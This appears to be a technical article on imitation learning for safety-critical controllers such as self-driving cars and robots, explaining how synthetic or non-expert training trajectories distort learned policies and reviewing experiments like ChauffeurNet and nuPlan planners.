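# Imitation learning from trajectories that misrepresent the expert, in safety-critical control

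## Why are controllers trained on trajectories the expert never produced?

Imitation learning methods build a controller by copying an expert, which may be a driver, a pilot or an existing control program. Engineers record what the expert observed and did, then fit a policy to these records. The policy is a rule that maps what the controller observes to an action, such as a steering angle, or to a short planned trajectory. Researchers have built such policies for cars, walking robots and drones.

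Recordings of the expert, or expert data, are expensive to collect. A competent expert also avoids dangerous situations, so the recordings contain few of them and few recoveries. Developers therefore add trajectories that the expert never produced. Some are synthetic (altered, recombined, simulated or generated), and others are real recordings of other, usually less skilled, operators. A policy reproduces the patterns in its training data, including any that the added trajectories introduced by mistake, and in a car or an aircraft this can injure people. Developers accept the risk because a policy trained only on expert data has a well-understood weakness.

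### Behaviour cloning

Consider a car that must keep to its lane. A person drives it for some hours while a computer stores, several times a second, the camera image s and the steering angle a that the driver chose. Behaviour cloning treats these pairs as an ordinary supervised learning problem, with the image as the question and the driver's angle as the right answer. If the policy π outputs a probability for each possible action, training adjusts its parameters to maximise the log-likelihood of what the driver did:

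maximise Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

If the policy outputs a single angle, training usually minimises the squared error:

minimise Σᵢ (π(sᵢ) − aᵢ)²

The two objectives agree when the probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around the predicted angle. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used the squared error in most of their experiments, fitting networks to 80 hours of simulated driving. Their networks also received a command such as "left" or "straight", because the same view of a junction calls for different steering on different routes. Dean Pomerleau had already trained a small network to steer a vehicle from coarse camera images at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s, as Bagnell (2015) recounts in *An Invitation to Imitation*.

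Both sums include only states the driver visited, so a policy can nearly optimize either one and still take any action in a state outside the recordings.

### How small errors grow

When a policy drives a car, its own steering determines the next camera image. Bagnell illustrates the problem this causes with a simplified car that can only steer left or right. Eventually the policy steers differently from the driver, and the car leaves the middle of the lane. The image now looks unlike most of the training images, so another error is more likely, and that error moves the car closer to the edge of the road, where there is the least training data. Covariate shift is the difference between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches when it acts. Compounding error is the growth of small action errors as each leads to less familiar states. In Bagnell's video-game version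 of the task, a linear predictor matched the driver's steering well, even on held-out data. It still failed three or four times a lap, and training on more recordings of the same kind did not fix the problem.

*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao et al., 2026) measured the shift in a modern driving model, using a set of 269 road turns in photorealistic simulators that other researchers had reconstructed from real driving logs. When the model planned from positions a human driver had reached, its planned position two seconds ahead fell outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2 to 3 per cent of frames inside a junction. The figure was 12 per cent when the model drove on from its own positions.

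Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get: the extra cost of a cloned policy can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate the theorem. Let the task consist of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost. Let ε be the probability that the policy π departs from the expert π* in the states the expert visits. Then

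J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

The policy has T chances to make its first mistake, each with probability ε, so the probability that it makes one during the run is at most Tε. After a mistake, the car may be in states that the training data don't cover, and it may incur the full loss at every remaining decision, of which there can be nearly T. Multiplying the probability Tε by a loss of up to T gives T²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to an inability to get back on track, and caps the loss at T because a run can't go wrong more often than it has decisions.

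For example, a controller that decides ten times a second makes 1,000 decisions in 100 seconds. If it errs once in a thousand decisions and one error doesn't lead to others, it makes about one mistake in that time. The quadratic bound for the same controller is 1,000 mistakes, which is the total number of decisions, so the bound guarantees nothing.

This quadratic growth is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where it occurs. In continuous control the growth can even be exponential. In many tasks, though, mistakes can be corrected quickly. For example, a competent driver who finds the car half a metre off centre can bring it back within seconds. For such tasks Ross and colleagues prove a bound that grows only in proportion to T if the policy's error rate is low in the states the policy itself reaches. Their algorithm, DAgger, is designed to meet that condition. It runs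 the current policy, asks the expert what the right action would have been in each state visited, adds the answers to the dataset, trains again and repeats. In Bagnell's driving game, DAgger brought failures close to zero with no more labelled examples than ordinary cloning had used.

However, DAgger requires letting an unfinished policy drive into bad situations, which is dangerous on a public road, and having an expert available to label them, which is slow. The expert also cannot show the policy how to recover from a state where recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, actively querying the expert does no better than cloning.

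### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the policy's predictions with recorded data not used in training, without moving the car. A closed-loop test gives the policy control of the car, in simulation or in reality, so each action affects later observations. Open-loop tests are repeatable, take few resources to run, and resemble the training objective, but that resemblance is also why they can miss the failures that covariate shift causes.

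Codevilla and colleagues trained a varied set of networks and compared their prediction error with their driving quality in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two were only weakly related, and networks with the same error could drive very differently. Part of the reason is that squared error ignores the direction of each error. A policy that steers one degree too far left, then one degree too far right, in alternation has the same squared error as one that always steers one degree too far left, but the first car wobbles slightly while the second leaves the lane. The strength of the relationship also depends on the error measure. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) gives a correlation with closed-loop success of 0.39 for squared error and more than 0.6 for mean absolute error.

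A policy can also predict well for the wrong reason. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) warn in *ChauffeurNet*, a paper on a driving policy developed at Waymo, that a network with access to the car's past motion may simply extrapolate it. In the recordings, a car that stops at a sign has already begun to slow down, so the network can predict the stop from the slowing and ignore the sign. In closed loop, the past motion comes from the policy's own driving, so a policy that brakes only when the car is already slowing never starts to brake.

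Newer open-loop scores predict closed-loop performance better than plain distance from the recorded path does. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results on NAVSIM with closed-loop scores in CARLA. NAVSIM is an open-loop benchmark that checks four-second plans for collisions, departures from the road and progress. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. For distance from the recorded path, the correlation was −0.36, too weak to distinguish from chance. The first correlation is based on eight methods and the second on seven, so the exact values are not very reliable.

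A score may rank policies correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough. Gao and colleagues tested four models whose plans succeeded on 86 to 95 per cent of NAVSIM's turns under a strict rule. When the models drove turns in three closed-loop simulators, they passed only 9 to 68 per cent, depending on the model and simulator, even though the rule was looser. NAVSIM's test states lie on or near a human driver's path, but few of the states in which a policy gets into difficulty are that close to it.

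### What makes control safety-critical

Control is safety-critical when failures are rare, damaging and often irreversible. In *Safety-Aware Imitation Learning via MPC-Guided Disturbance Injection*, Qiu, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) define a failure set, the states x for which some function l(x) is zero or less. For a robot among obstacles, l(x) might be the distance to the nearest one. The policy must complete its task without ever entering this set. It can seldom practise on the real machine until it succeeds. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note that real attempts use up equipment, time and human supervision, and that a failed attempt may break something or leave the robot where its original plan no longer works.

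Ordinary training gives these states very little weight. The error rate ε is an average over the states the expert visits. If near-collisions make up one frame in 10,000, a policy that gets all of them wrong adds only 0.0001 to its error rate, and a developer who looks at the average will probably not notice.

More expert data helps less than one would hope, because a expert worth copying is cautious and stays away from the failure set. Qiu and colleagues saw this with a simulated four-legged robot that learned from a conservative planning program. Extra demonstrations seldom came near an obstacle, and the safety of the cloned policy improved slowly. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples of real driving, equivalent to about 60 days of continuous driving, and none included a real collision. Their purely imitative policy still got stuck behind, or hit, vehicles parked in narrow streets.

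### Where the added trajectories come from

The missing states have to come from somewhere else, and each needs an action to go with it. Five origins are common.

- Perturbed-and-recovered expert trajectories: developers push the expert off course, either on the recording afterwards (as in ChauffeurNet) or while the expert is in control, and train the policy on the way back.
- Recombined expert trajectories: software cuts recordings into pieces and joins pieces from different runs, so that each piece is the expert's own but the whole is a journey nobody made.
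- Pseudo-expert labels in simulation: an algorithm chooses the actions in states the real expert never visited, often with privileged information such as the exact position of every vehicle.
- Output of generative models: a model fitted to recorded trajectories produces new ones, inventing states and actions together.
- Supplementary data: real trajectories of someone or something other than the expert, for example the other vehicles that a recording car observes, which Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, list among the sources of supervision for driving policies.

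The same program can be an expert in one project and a pseudo-expert in another. Codevilla and colleagues set out to imitate an automated navigator, so its simulated drives were their expert data. If they had wanted to imitate human drivers and used the navigator to fill gaps, they would have had to ask how well its actions substituted for human ones.

### Three ways to misrepresent an expert

A dataset gives each pair of state and action a certain share, and this share has two factors:

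p(s, a) = p(s) · p(a | s)

p(s) is how often state s occurs, and p(a | s) is how often action a occurs in that state. Added data can misrepresent either factor, and it can also contain trajectories that could not occur in a real drive.

A trajectory that contains actions the expert would not take in the given states misrepresents p(a | s), the expert's distribution of actions given the state. For example, when the lane-keeping car is half a metre too far right, its driver would ease it back over a few seconds, but the synthetic trajectory steers it back sharply in one second.

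Added frames can distort p(s), the distribution of situations in the dataset, even if every correction is exactly what the driver would have done. If half of the added frames show a car about to hit the kerb, the dataset makes near-accidents look routine.

A trajectory can be impossible physically or in context. A car cannot physically take a bend tighter than its tyres can hold, or jump suddenly from one position to another where two recordings meet. A path that a car could follow on an empty road is impossible in context if it runs through a parked van, or if the surrounding traffic carries on exactly as recorded after the car swerves in front of it.

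These faults can occur separately. A drivable trajectory can contain the wrong action, and a set of corrections can be far too large even if every correction in it is right. A trajectory isn't faulty just because it starts in a state the expert would never have reached, since such trajectories are usually added to supply those states.

### State coverage and action fidelity

Added data can be judged on two separate properties, state coverage and action fidelity. State coverage is how fully the training data spans the states the controller meets in use. Action fidelity is how closely the actions in synthetic data match what the expert would do in the same states. Expert recordings contain the expert's actions by definition, but they cover dangerous states poorly. A program that steers at random around a simulated town would cover dangerous states well, but its actions would be a poor match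 for the expert's.

The method of Qiu and colleagues shows that training data can cover states the expert would avoid and still record the expert's own actions. While the expert controls the robot, an algorithm adds a disturbance d that pushes it towards obstacles. The robot executes π*(x) + d, but the dataset stores only π*(x), the action the expert chose. Storing the executed action instead would cover the same states but teach the policy to head for obstacles. With 80 demonstrations in simulation, the policy collided in about 25 per cent of runs, less often than one trained by plain behaviour cloning but still too often for a real machine.

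Training data also has to cover the right states. In the LaWanle experiments, Gao and colleagues retrained part of an open-source lane-keeping model. In one simulator, the model passed 19 per cent of turns before retraining, 51 per cent after training on driving logs, and 76 per cent after a DAgger stage in which a teacher labelled states the model had reached by itself. They then added recovery data by pushing the car off its line at turns and labelling the way back. The model recovered from 23 of 27 such pushes, compared with 14 for a control that trained equally long without the new data. On undisturbed turns, it did no better than the control in any of the three simulators, apparently because the artificial deviations were not the ones that mattered.

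Action fidelity is harder to check because there is no recorded action to compare with in states the expert never visited. A developer must either put the expert in those states or rely on a model of what the expert would have done.

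## How does unrepresentative data change what a policy does?

Adding trajectories that misrepresent the expert can change the trained policy in six main ways. Several can occur in one dataset, but they have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

### Conflicting labels

Pooled data can contain different actions for the same state. Let n(s) be the number of times state s occurs in the pooled data, and n(s, a) the number of times action a accompanies it. Behaviour cloning looks for probabilities π(a | s) that add up to 1 and maximise

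Σₐ n(s, a) log π(a | s)

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so n(s, a) / π(a | s) must be the same for every action in the data. The probabilities are therefore proportional to the counts:

π(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s)

Now let λ(s) be the share of added examples among all examples of state s, and let p_E and p_S be the action probabilities in the expert data and the added data. Splitting the counts by source gives

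π(a | s) = (1 − λ(s)) · p_E(a | s) + λ(s) · p_S(a | s)

The cloned policy is a mixture of the expert and whatever produced the other trajectories. If the policy outputs a single number and is trained to minimise squared error, that number is the average of the two sources' mean actions, weighted as in the mixture.

The weight λ(s) is the synthetic share in that state, which can be far from the share in the whole dataset. Suppose 10 per cent of 100,000 frames are synthetic. Half a metre from the kerb, where the driver hardly ever went, there may be 50 expert frames and 950 synthetic ones. The synthetic share there is 95 per cent, so the synthetic actions almost completely determine what the policy does near the kerb.

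Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Offline Imitation With Supplementary Dataset*, tested pooling expert and supplementary data on four simulated walking and running machines, with a single expert trajectory for each. In one test, the supplementary data contained clean expert-like trajectories and copies that covered the expert's states but had noisy actions. Cloning the pooled data gave worse results than cloning the expert trajectory alone. In another test, the supplementary trajectories came from a different agent's training history, and pooling gave better results than the expert trajectory alone.

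Their theory explains why pooling can help or hurt. In the worst case, wrong actions in the expert's own states leave a shortfall that no amount of further data removes. If the added trajectories never visit the expert's states, the guarantee is of the same order as for expert data alone, whatever actions they contain. That guarantee already allows for the worst outcome once the policy leaves the expert's states, so bad actions there can't weaken it, but they can still make a car crash. The theory also treats every state separately, while a neural network generalises, so training on a wrong action just beside the expert's path can change the network's output on the path.

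*How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (2024) therefore proposes following the expert exactly in states the expert visited and cloning selected other behaviour only outside them. The conflict can also arise within a single source. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that when people demonstrate a task imperfectly, the standard loss trains the robot to imitate their mistakes too.

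Adding random noise to recorded expert actions is an easy way to make new trajectories, but the results often fail at the task. *Adversarial Imitation Learning with Trajectorial Augmentation and Correction* (Antotsiou, Ciliberto and Kim, 2021) reports how often noisy versions of expert action sequences still completed the task. The rate was 0.7 per cent for a simulated running robot, 4 per cent for balancing a pendulum, 21 per cent for a robot hand opening a door, and about 60 per cent for both handling a pen and hammering a nail. A developer who stored these sequences as expert data without checking them would add mostly failures in three of the five tasks.

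### Averaging of distinct manoeuvres

Two safe actions can still conflict. A policy trained to minimise squared error is drawn towards the mean of the demonstrated actions, and Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that the mean of several distinct manoeuvres is usually not one of them.

Suppose a car is parked in the middle of a wide street with room on both sides, and a vehicle has to shift at least 0.8 m from the centre line to clear it. The expert always shifts 1 m left. Developers add synthetic passes that shift 1 m right, and these make up 30 per cent of the data for this situation. Counting left as positive, the best squared-error policy shifts

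0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 m

Consider a policy trained with mean squared error on trajectories that all pass a parked car safely, 70 per cent by shifting 1 m left and 30 per cent by shifting 1 m right. The policy learns the average shift, 0.4 m left, and hits the car. If q is the share of right-hand passes, the average shift is 1 − 2q metres left, and the policy collides whenever q is between 10 and 90 per cent. Training will not correct this, because the collision course has a mean squared error of 0.84 m², compared with 1.20 m² for a policy that always passes safely on the left. Absolute error would do better in this case because it is smallest at the median, which is 1 m left as long as most passes go left.

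When demonstrations split between two actions, a cloned policy can choose an action in between. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) used 100 demonstrations of a robot pushing a block past an obstacle, half to the left and half to the right. The cloned policy pushed the block straight into the obstacle. In a small example from *ABC* (2022), the demonstrated actions clustered around −1 and 1, and behaviour cloning predicted −0.07.

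On real roads the effect is milder. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared several kinds of steering model on three stretches where a side road might draw the car off course, with three drives per model on each. The regression model had a swerve rate of 89 per cent, counting slight swerves as half, compared with 44 per cent for a model that chose among discrete steering angles and 33 per cent for a mixture density network, which outputs several bell curves instead of one number. However, the models that swerved less did not need fewer interventions overall. The researchers attributed this to how little of the route required a choice between manoeuvres.

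Datres and colleagues found something similar in standard simulated robot benchmarks. These contain few states with clearly distinct manoeuvres, and plain regression remains competitive on them. So averaging may be a small problem in ordinary recordings but a large one after augmentation, because a synthetic trajectory can add a second manoeuvre where the expert had only one. This might also be why a regression planner got worse with added simulated data in the SimScale driving experiments, which the next section describes.

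### Multimodal policies as a partial remedy

A multimodal policy can give high probability to several separate actions in the same state. Diffusion policies, a common kind, start with random numbers and remove noise in steps, guided by the observation, to produce an action. Different starting numbers can lead to different actions. Researchers often test multimodal policies on forked demonstrations like those in *Behavior Transformers* (2022), where some paths go left around two central blocks and others go right. In the parked-car example, a policy that matched the data would pass on the left 70 per cent of the time and on the right 30 per cent, and would clear the car either way.

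This solves the averaging problem but not the problem of conflicting labels, because a multimodal policy is trained to match the mixture, wrong actions included. Suppose the policy samples from its data and 3 per cent of the labels in some recurring encounter are unsafe. The probability of at least one unsafe choice in 50 independent encounters is

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

or about 78 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the developer would have to reduce the unsafe labels to about one in 5,000.

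Averaging the labels would have hidden this fault. Suppose 97 per cent of the labels at the parked car were "1 m left" and 3 per cent were "straight on". A policy trained with squared error would shift 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97 m left and clear the car every time, while a sampling policy would drive into it in 3 per cent of encounters. A developer who replaces regression with sampling therefore has to check more strictly for rare bad labels.

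One compromise is to take the most probable action instead of sampling. ChauffeurNet (Bansal et al.) does this by predicting a probability for each possible next position of the car and picking the most probable one. This removes the effect of rare bad labels, but not of bad labels in a state where the wrong action is the most common one, as it could be near the kerb in the earlier example.

Diffusion policies also need a lot of data to reproduce the mixture of actions in the demonstrations. In *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used an artificial task with four equally good kinds of action for every observation. When they trained a policy on 1,000 observation-action pairs, each with a different observation, it memorised the one action paired with each observation and ignored the other three kinds.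 When the 1,000 pairs instead covered 10 observations with 100 actions each, the policy chose all four kinds equally often. With 100,000 pairs, it recovered all four kinds even from one action per observation.

A policy that has memorised an unsafe action in one situation will probably repeat it every time it meets that situation, and may never choose it in others. The outcomes of repeated encounters are then not independent, so a car that passes the same spot every day could fail there every time.

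Even multimodal policies do not avoid averaging completely. Datres and colleagues treat a diffusion policy as a function that turns random noise into an action. If the function is smooth and can produce passes on both the left and the right, it must either switch very sharply between them or put some of its actions in between, where the parked car is. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) also reports that a basic diffusion policy for city driving could express both left and right turns, but could be inconsistent when it had no route to follow.

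### A learned propensity

Adding correctly labeled data can still make a policy act wrongly if it changes how often situations occur in the dataset. For example, a camera image may be compatible with several states. The cloned action for that image is an average of the actions labeled in those states, weighted by how common each state is in the data. A policy that observed the full state and could represent any rule would not be affected, because the mixture formula depends only on the labels within each state.

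Suppose a driver can tell that a waiting pedestrian is about to step into the road from a slight movement that the camera can't detect. The driver brakes at 5 m/s² for these pedestrians and does not brake for the others. If 2 per cent of waiting pedestrians are about to step out, a policy trained with squared error learns the average and brakes at 0.1 m/s² for everyone waiting, which is barely noticeable and does not help those who step out. If the developers then add more of these dangerous cases until they make up 40 per cent of the data on waiting pedestrians, the policy brakes at 2 m/s² for everyone waiting, even though every label is what the driver would have done.

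Bansal and colleagues anticipated this problem and gave altered examples one tenth of the weight of real ones, "to avoid learning a propensity for perturbed driving". In *CCIL*, a paper on imitation learning for city driving, Guo, Jing and colleagues (2023) also consider such a tendency likely when developers generate recoveries by rule. Both groups expect the tendency but do not report measuring it.

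ChauffeurNet's altered trajectories show another way the same fault can arise. The developers moved the middle of a recorded path by up to half a metre along each axis, turned the car by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve from the original start through the altered point to the original end. The car therefore leaves its lane before the altered point and recovers after it. ChauffeurNet learned from the recovery, but a policy trained on examples from the whole curve would also learn to leave the lane.

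Overrepresenting dangerous cases in training can make a policy usefully cautious. *CW-ERM* (2022) gave extra weight to training cases related to front collisions. In one test scene, the ordinary policy drove into a junction and hit a car coming from the right, while the reweighted policy waited. The same change in frequency can also cause needless braking if the policy can't reliably tell dangerous scenes from ordinary ones.

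### Broken context

A driving log records how other road users responded to the original vehicle. If developers change that vehicle's path and replay everything else, the responses no longer match what the vehicle does. *Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) explicitly simplifies the problem by assuming that the rest of the world moves exactly as in the log, even when the simulated car acts differently from the recorded one. Only the car's own motion then needs a model, so a computer can work out the results of many alternative actions from one recording.

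*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025), from the driver-assistance company comma.ai, describes the counterfactual problem, which arises when a recorded drive is replayed with the car's path altered. The other cars still move as they did in the recording, so a neighbouring driver who might have reacted to a swerve carries on as before. A policy can draw two kinds of wrong conclusion from this. If the altered car cuts in sharply and the recorded car behind happens to stay clear, cutting in looks harmless. If the car behind slows down because the original vehicle had slowed down, the policy may learn to use that car's braking as a cue for its own, although on the road the car behind would brake only after the policy's car had.

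Shifting the car's position in the training data can also make its recorded history inconsistent with the scene. If developers move the car half a metre to the right in the current frame but keep its past positions, the history contains a sideways jump, and the policy can infer from the jump's size exactly how far to steer back. On the road a car drifts gradually, without a jump, so a policy that relies on this cue may not correct the drift at all. ChauffeurNet avoids the jump by using a smooth curve. It also removes the past positions from half of the training examples, so that the network has to predict the next movement from the road, the signs and the traffic.

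Even an accurate record of a car's past motion can mislead a policy. Guo and colleagues describe an "inertia problem": a car that is standing still in the recordings usually stays still for the next moment, so a policy can learn to associate low speed with no acceleration and then have trouble setting off again. They removed the car's past path from the input, but positions measured relative to the car still revealed how it had moved. They therefore pointed the coordinate axes at the car's destination instead of along its heading, and added random noise to the origin at every time step. They report that leaving out the history markedly reduced how often the car left the road. However, the policy then has to predict the car's path without knowing how it was moving, which they acknowledge is harder.

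### Shortcuts

Synthetic samples often contain traces of how they were made. If a trace predicts the right action, the policy will learn to rely on it and will fail when it is absent.

Goff and colleagues encountered this problem in a simulator that shifts the camera's viewpoint. The software estimates the distance to every point in a recorded image, then redraws the points as they would appear from a new position. Errors in the distances, surfaces hidden in the original image and wrong reflections leave visible defects, which get worse as the new position moves away from the original. A policy can therefore use the defects to judge how far the car has been displaced, which almost tells it how far to steer back. The researchers found that their policy did this, and they call it cheating. On a real road, the camera image has no such defects, however far the car has drifted.

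During training, random noise added to the output of the network's image-processing part limited that output to about 700 bits of information, which is meant to be enough for the road but too little for fine details of the rendering. The resulting policy passed all 24 lane-centring tests in MetaDrive, a conventional simulator whose images don't have the rendering defects of the training simulator, so it had learned to respond to the road. A policy trained only on recorded driving passed 5 of the 24. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement was due to the noise, since the better policy had also practised in simulation.

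Synthetic data can also create a shortcut by being too uniform. In *SynthICL*, Qian, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to repeat a task after seeing one demonstration. In their generated data, the camera on the robot's wrist could record almost the same image whenever the gripper reached the same point in the task. A policy might then learn to close the gripper only when the current image closely matched the one in the demonstration, which seldom happens in real grasps. To prevent this, they shifted each generated gripper pose by about half a centimetre and rotated it by about five degrees.

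### Errors inherited from a generator

Developers sometimes train a model on the available recordings and use it to generate more. The model has the same gaps as the recordings, and the policy then trains on the model's mistakes. In driving, the gaps include hazardous movements. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on simulating driving video, notes that it is infeasible to collect a wide range of these movements on real roads.

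Goff and colleagues built a world model, a network that generates the next camera image from earlier images and the car's position, and trained it on up to 400,000 one-minute segments of human driving. They then commanded a smooth sideways movement of half a metre and used a separate network to estimate how far the car had moved in the generated video. Averaged over 1,500 runs, the movement was in the right direction but smaller than commanded. People mostly keep to their lane, and the model may have picked up that tendency. When a policy is trained in this simulator, its steering errors would have milder visible consequences than on the road. Goff and colleagues' policy still passed all 24 lane-centring tests, so the distortion was tolerable for keeping a lane, but this is weak evidence of how the policy would handle emergency swerves.

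Software that repairs bad trajectories can have the same problem. Antotsiou and colleagues trained a network to correct the noisy action sequences described above. It raised the success rate from 0.7 to 97.6 per cent for the running robot and from 21 to 56 per cent for the door, but lowered it from 58 to 46 per cent for the pen. The amount of data alone does not explain the difference, because the running robot's corrector had only 3 demonstrations and the pen's had 25. The researchers suspect that success in the pen task is harder to infer from demonstrations. In the three hand tasks, they checked the outcome of each corrected trajectory and discarded the unsuccessful ones, which requires a simulator and a clear definition of success.

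### More data of the same kind

Collecting more data from the same sources in the same proportions reduces random error but leaves the data just as unrepresentative. The labels still conflict, so the policy trained with squared error converges more precisely on 0.4 m at the parked car. Replayed traffic still does not respond, and rendering defects still correlate with the right action. More samples from a generator cannot fill gaps in what it learned, though more real recordings might. Habits are a partial exception, because more data and a larger network can weaken those that come from limited capacity, though not those that come from an ambiguous image.

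More data clearly helps when a diffusion policy has memorised single actions, as in the experiment with 100,000 pairs. It does so by bringing the policy closer to the distribution in the data, so the benefit is limited by how well that distribution represents the expert.

In Qian and colleagues' experiments, a large volume of data achieved little by itself. They generated 3 million trajectories with each of several programs and tested the resulting policies on a real robot. Two of the programs placed the gripper at random when grasping an object, often where a real gripper could not have held it. The policies trained on these trajectories succeeded in 9 and 11 per cent of attempts. A policy trained on the same number of trajectories, but with valid grasps and realistic images, succeeded in 79 per cent.

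## What have experiments found when controllers imitated altered trajectories?

Most experiments with altered trajectories come from automated driving, and most displace the car and give the policy a path to copy from the new position. This has usually improved driving, sometimes by a lot. The studies disagree about which path the policy should copy, and in some the altered data made one aspect of the driving worse.

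### Learning to return to the lane

According to *CW-ERM*, DAVE-2, a neural driving system from 2016, learned from altered camera images and from video taken by three cameras. ChauffeurNet (2018) learned from whole trajectories that were altered by bending recorded paths around a displaced midpoint.

Bansal and colleagues discarded altered paths that curved too sharply to be practical. They deliberately kept paths that hit other vehicles or left the road, because their real recordings contained no collisions to learn from. A policy that simply copied these paths would learn to crash, so the researchers added penalties for bad outcomes. For example, the network outputs a map B of where the car is likely to be at each future moment, and the collision penalty measures how much B overlaps with a map Obj of the space that other road users occupy:

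L = (1 / WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

Here W and H are the width and height of the map in pixels. On ordinary recordings, this penalty has no effect once the policy predicts a path close to the driver's, which never touches anything. Altered paths that end in collisions keep the penalty active, but on those paths the imitation loss pulls the policy towards the collision while the penalty pushes it away. To weaken imitation, the researchers halved the weight of the imitation loss throughout in one version. In another, which they call imitation dropout, they switched the loss off for a random half of the training examples.

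One experiment compared five versions of a driving policy in simulation, with 20 variations of each test situation. In one situation, the car approached a bend while off centre and pointing the wrong way. The version without altered trajectories never recovered. With altered trajectories added, the policy recovered in the half of the runs with lower starting speeds. The two versions with penalties and weaker imitation recovered in all 20 runs.

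When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, four of the five versions hit it about half the time, including the version with altered trajectories but no penalties. The version with imitation dropout collided in only 10 per cent of runs, and in some runs the car approached too fast for any driver to avoid the vehicle. So the altered trajectories by themselves taught the policy to return to its lane, which is what they demonstrate, but did not noticeably help with parked cars. But when the car came up quickly behind a slow vehicle, the imitation dropout version twice tried to pass and grazed the edge of the road. The version with a halved imitation loss handled those cases better.

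All the versions with altered data gave it one tenth of the weight of real data. If there are n_S synthetic and n_E expert examples, and each synthetic example has weight w, the synthetic share of the total weight is

w · n_S / (w · n_S + n_E)

If half of the examples are synthetic and w is 0.1, the synthetic share is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 9 per cent. In the earlier example near the kerb, where 950 of 1,000 frames were synthetic, the same weight reduces the share only to 95 / 145, or about 66 per cent. A small weight therefore limits the effect of synthetic actions on ordinary driving, where expert data are plentiful, but those actions still dominate in states the expert rarely visited, which is useful if they are right. Bansal and colleagues did not compare weights, so their experiments do not show whether one tenth was a good choice.

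*CW-ERM* reports a second test of training with displaced cars, on a much larger set of scenes. The policy learned from 180 hours of driving in San Francisco and Palo Alto. The developers added random noise to the car's position, heading and speed in some training examples, and left out any example in which the displaced car would have been in a collision. In simulated drives on held-out scenes, the policy trained with displaced examples had 14 front collisions and 55 side collisions, compared with 67 and 97 for the policy trained without them. The 95 per cent intervals for front collisions, 8 to 24 and 53 to 85, do not overlap. The other vehicles only replayed their recorded movements, so some of these collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

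### The recorded path or a computed one

Suppose developers move a car half a metre to the right of its recorded position. They could train the policy to copy the driver's actual path, which starts half a metre to the left of the displaced car, or a computed path that starts at the displaced car and merges smoothly with the driver's. The computed path looks like the better label, because a real car cannot jump sideways.

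In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that imitating altered trajectories usually made performance worse. They used nuPlan, a dataset of 1,300 hours of driving in four cities with a closed-loop simulator. Their policies received a map, a route and the positions of other road users instead of camera images, and planned eight seconds ahead. A separate controller, the tracker, turned each plan into steering and acceleration. They tested the policies in 280 scenarios of 15 seconds each, using a score from 0 to 100 that combined compliance with traffic rules, progress, vehicle dynamics and resemblance to human driving.

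The researchers applied up to three alterations: displacing the car at random, shifting the coordinates to centre on the displaced car, and replacing the driver's future path with one from an optimisation program. The table gives the scores when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements.

| What the policy knows about its own car | No alteration | Displaced | Displaced and re-centred | With computed path as well |
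|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 65.84 | not tested | not tested | 65.14 |
| Position and heading | 71.86 | 74.28 | 85.99 | 81.35 |
| Also speed and acceleration | 80.67 | 79.85 | 81.76 | 82.10 |
| Also steering, with random dropout | 77.28 | 77.70 | 86.48 | 82.95 |

In the last row, training hid the car's speed, acceleration and steering at random, so that the policy could not depend on them.

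Displacing the car in training examples helped little until the researchers re-centred the coordinates on it. In use, the car is always at the centre of its own coordinates, so an off-centre car in training gives the policy a shortcut to the right correction that is missing in use. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training inputs must resemble those in use. With re-centring, the policy given only the car's position and heading scored 14 points higher than it did with unaltered trajectories.

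The computed path then lowered this policy's score by 4.6 points, about a third of that gain, and the dropout policy's score by 3.5. Both policies also lost points when the other vehicles reacted to the car, 2.8 and 4.5 respectively. Cheng and colleagues suggest that one possible reason is that the computed paths do not match the distribution of the expert's trajectories. The driver's own path keeps that distribution, and the tracker can easily smooth out a small jump at the start.

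A difference in how strongly the policies correct could also explain the scores. A policy that copies the driver's path learns to aim for the right line at once, while one that copies the computed path learns to approach it gradually. The stronger correction alone might keep the car closer to its lane. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the computed paths with real recoveries by human drivers, which the researchers did not do.

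The policy that also knew its speed and acceleration is an exception, since its score rose from 81.76 to 82.10 with the computed path. However, none of the alterations changed this policy's score much. Cheng and colleagues think its main problem was that it extrapolated from its current motion, which altered positions do not fix. If the score is an average over 280 scenarios, a single scenario going from near 0 to near 100 would produce the gain of 0.34 points, whereas the loss of 4.6 points would take about 13 scenarios changing that much. The researchers report one score per policy without error estimates, so it is unclear how much the scores would vary if they repeated the training.

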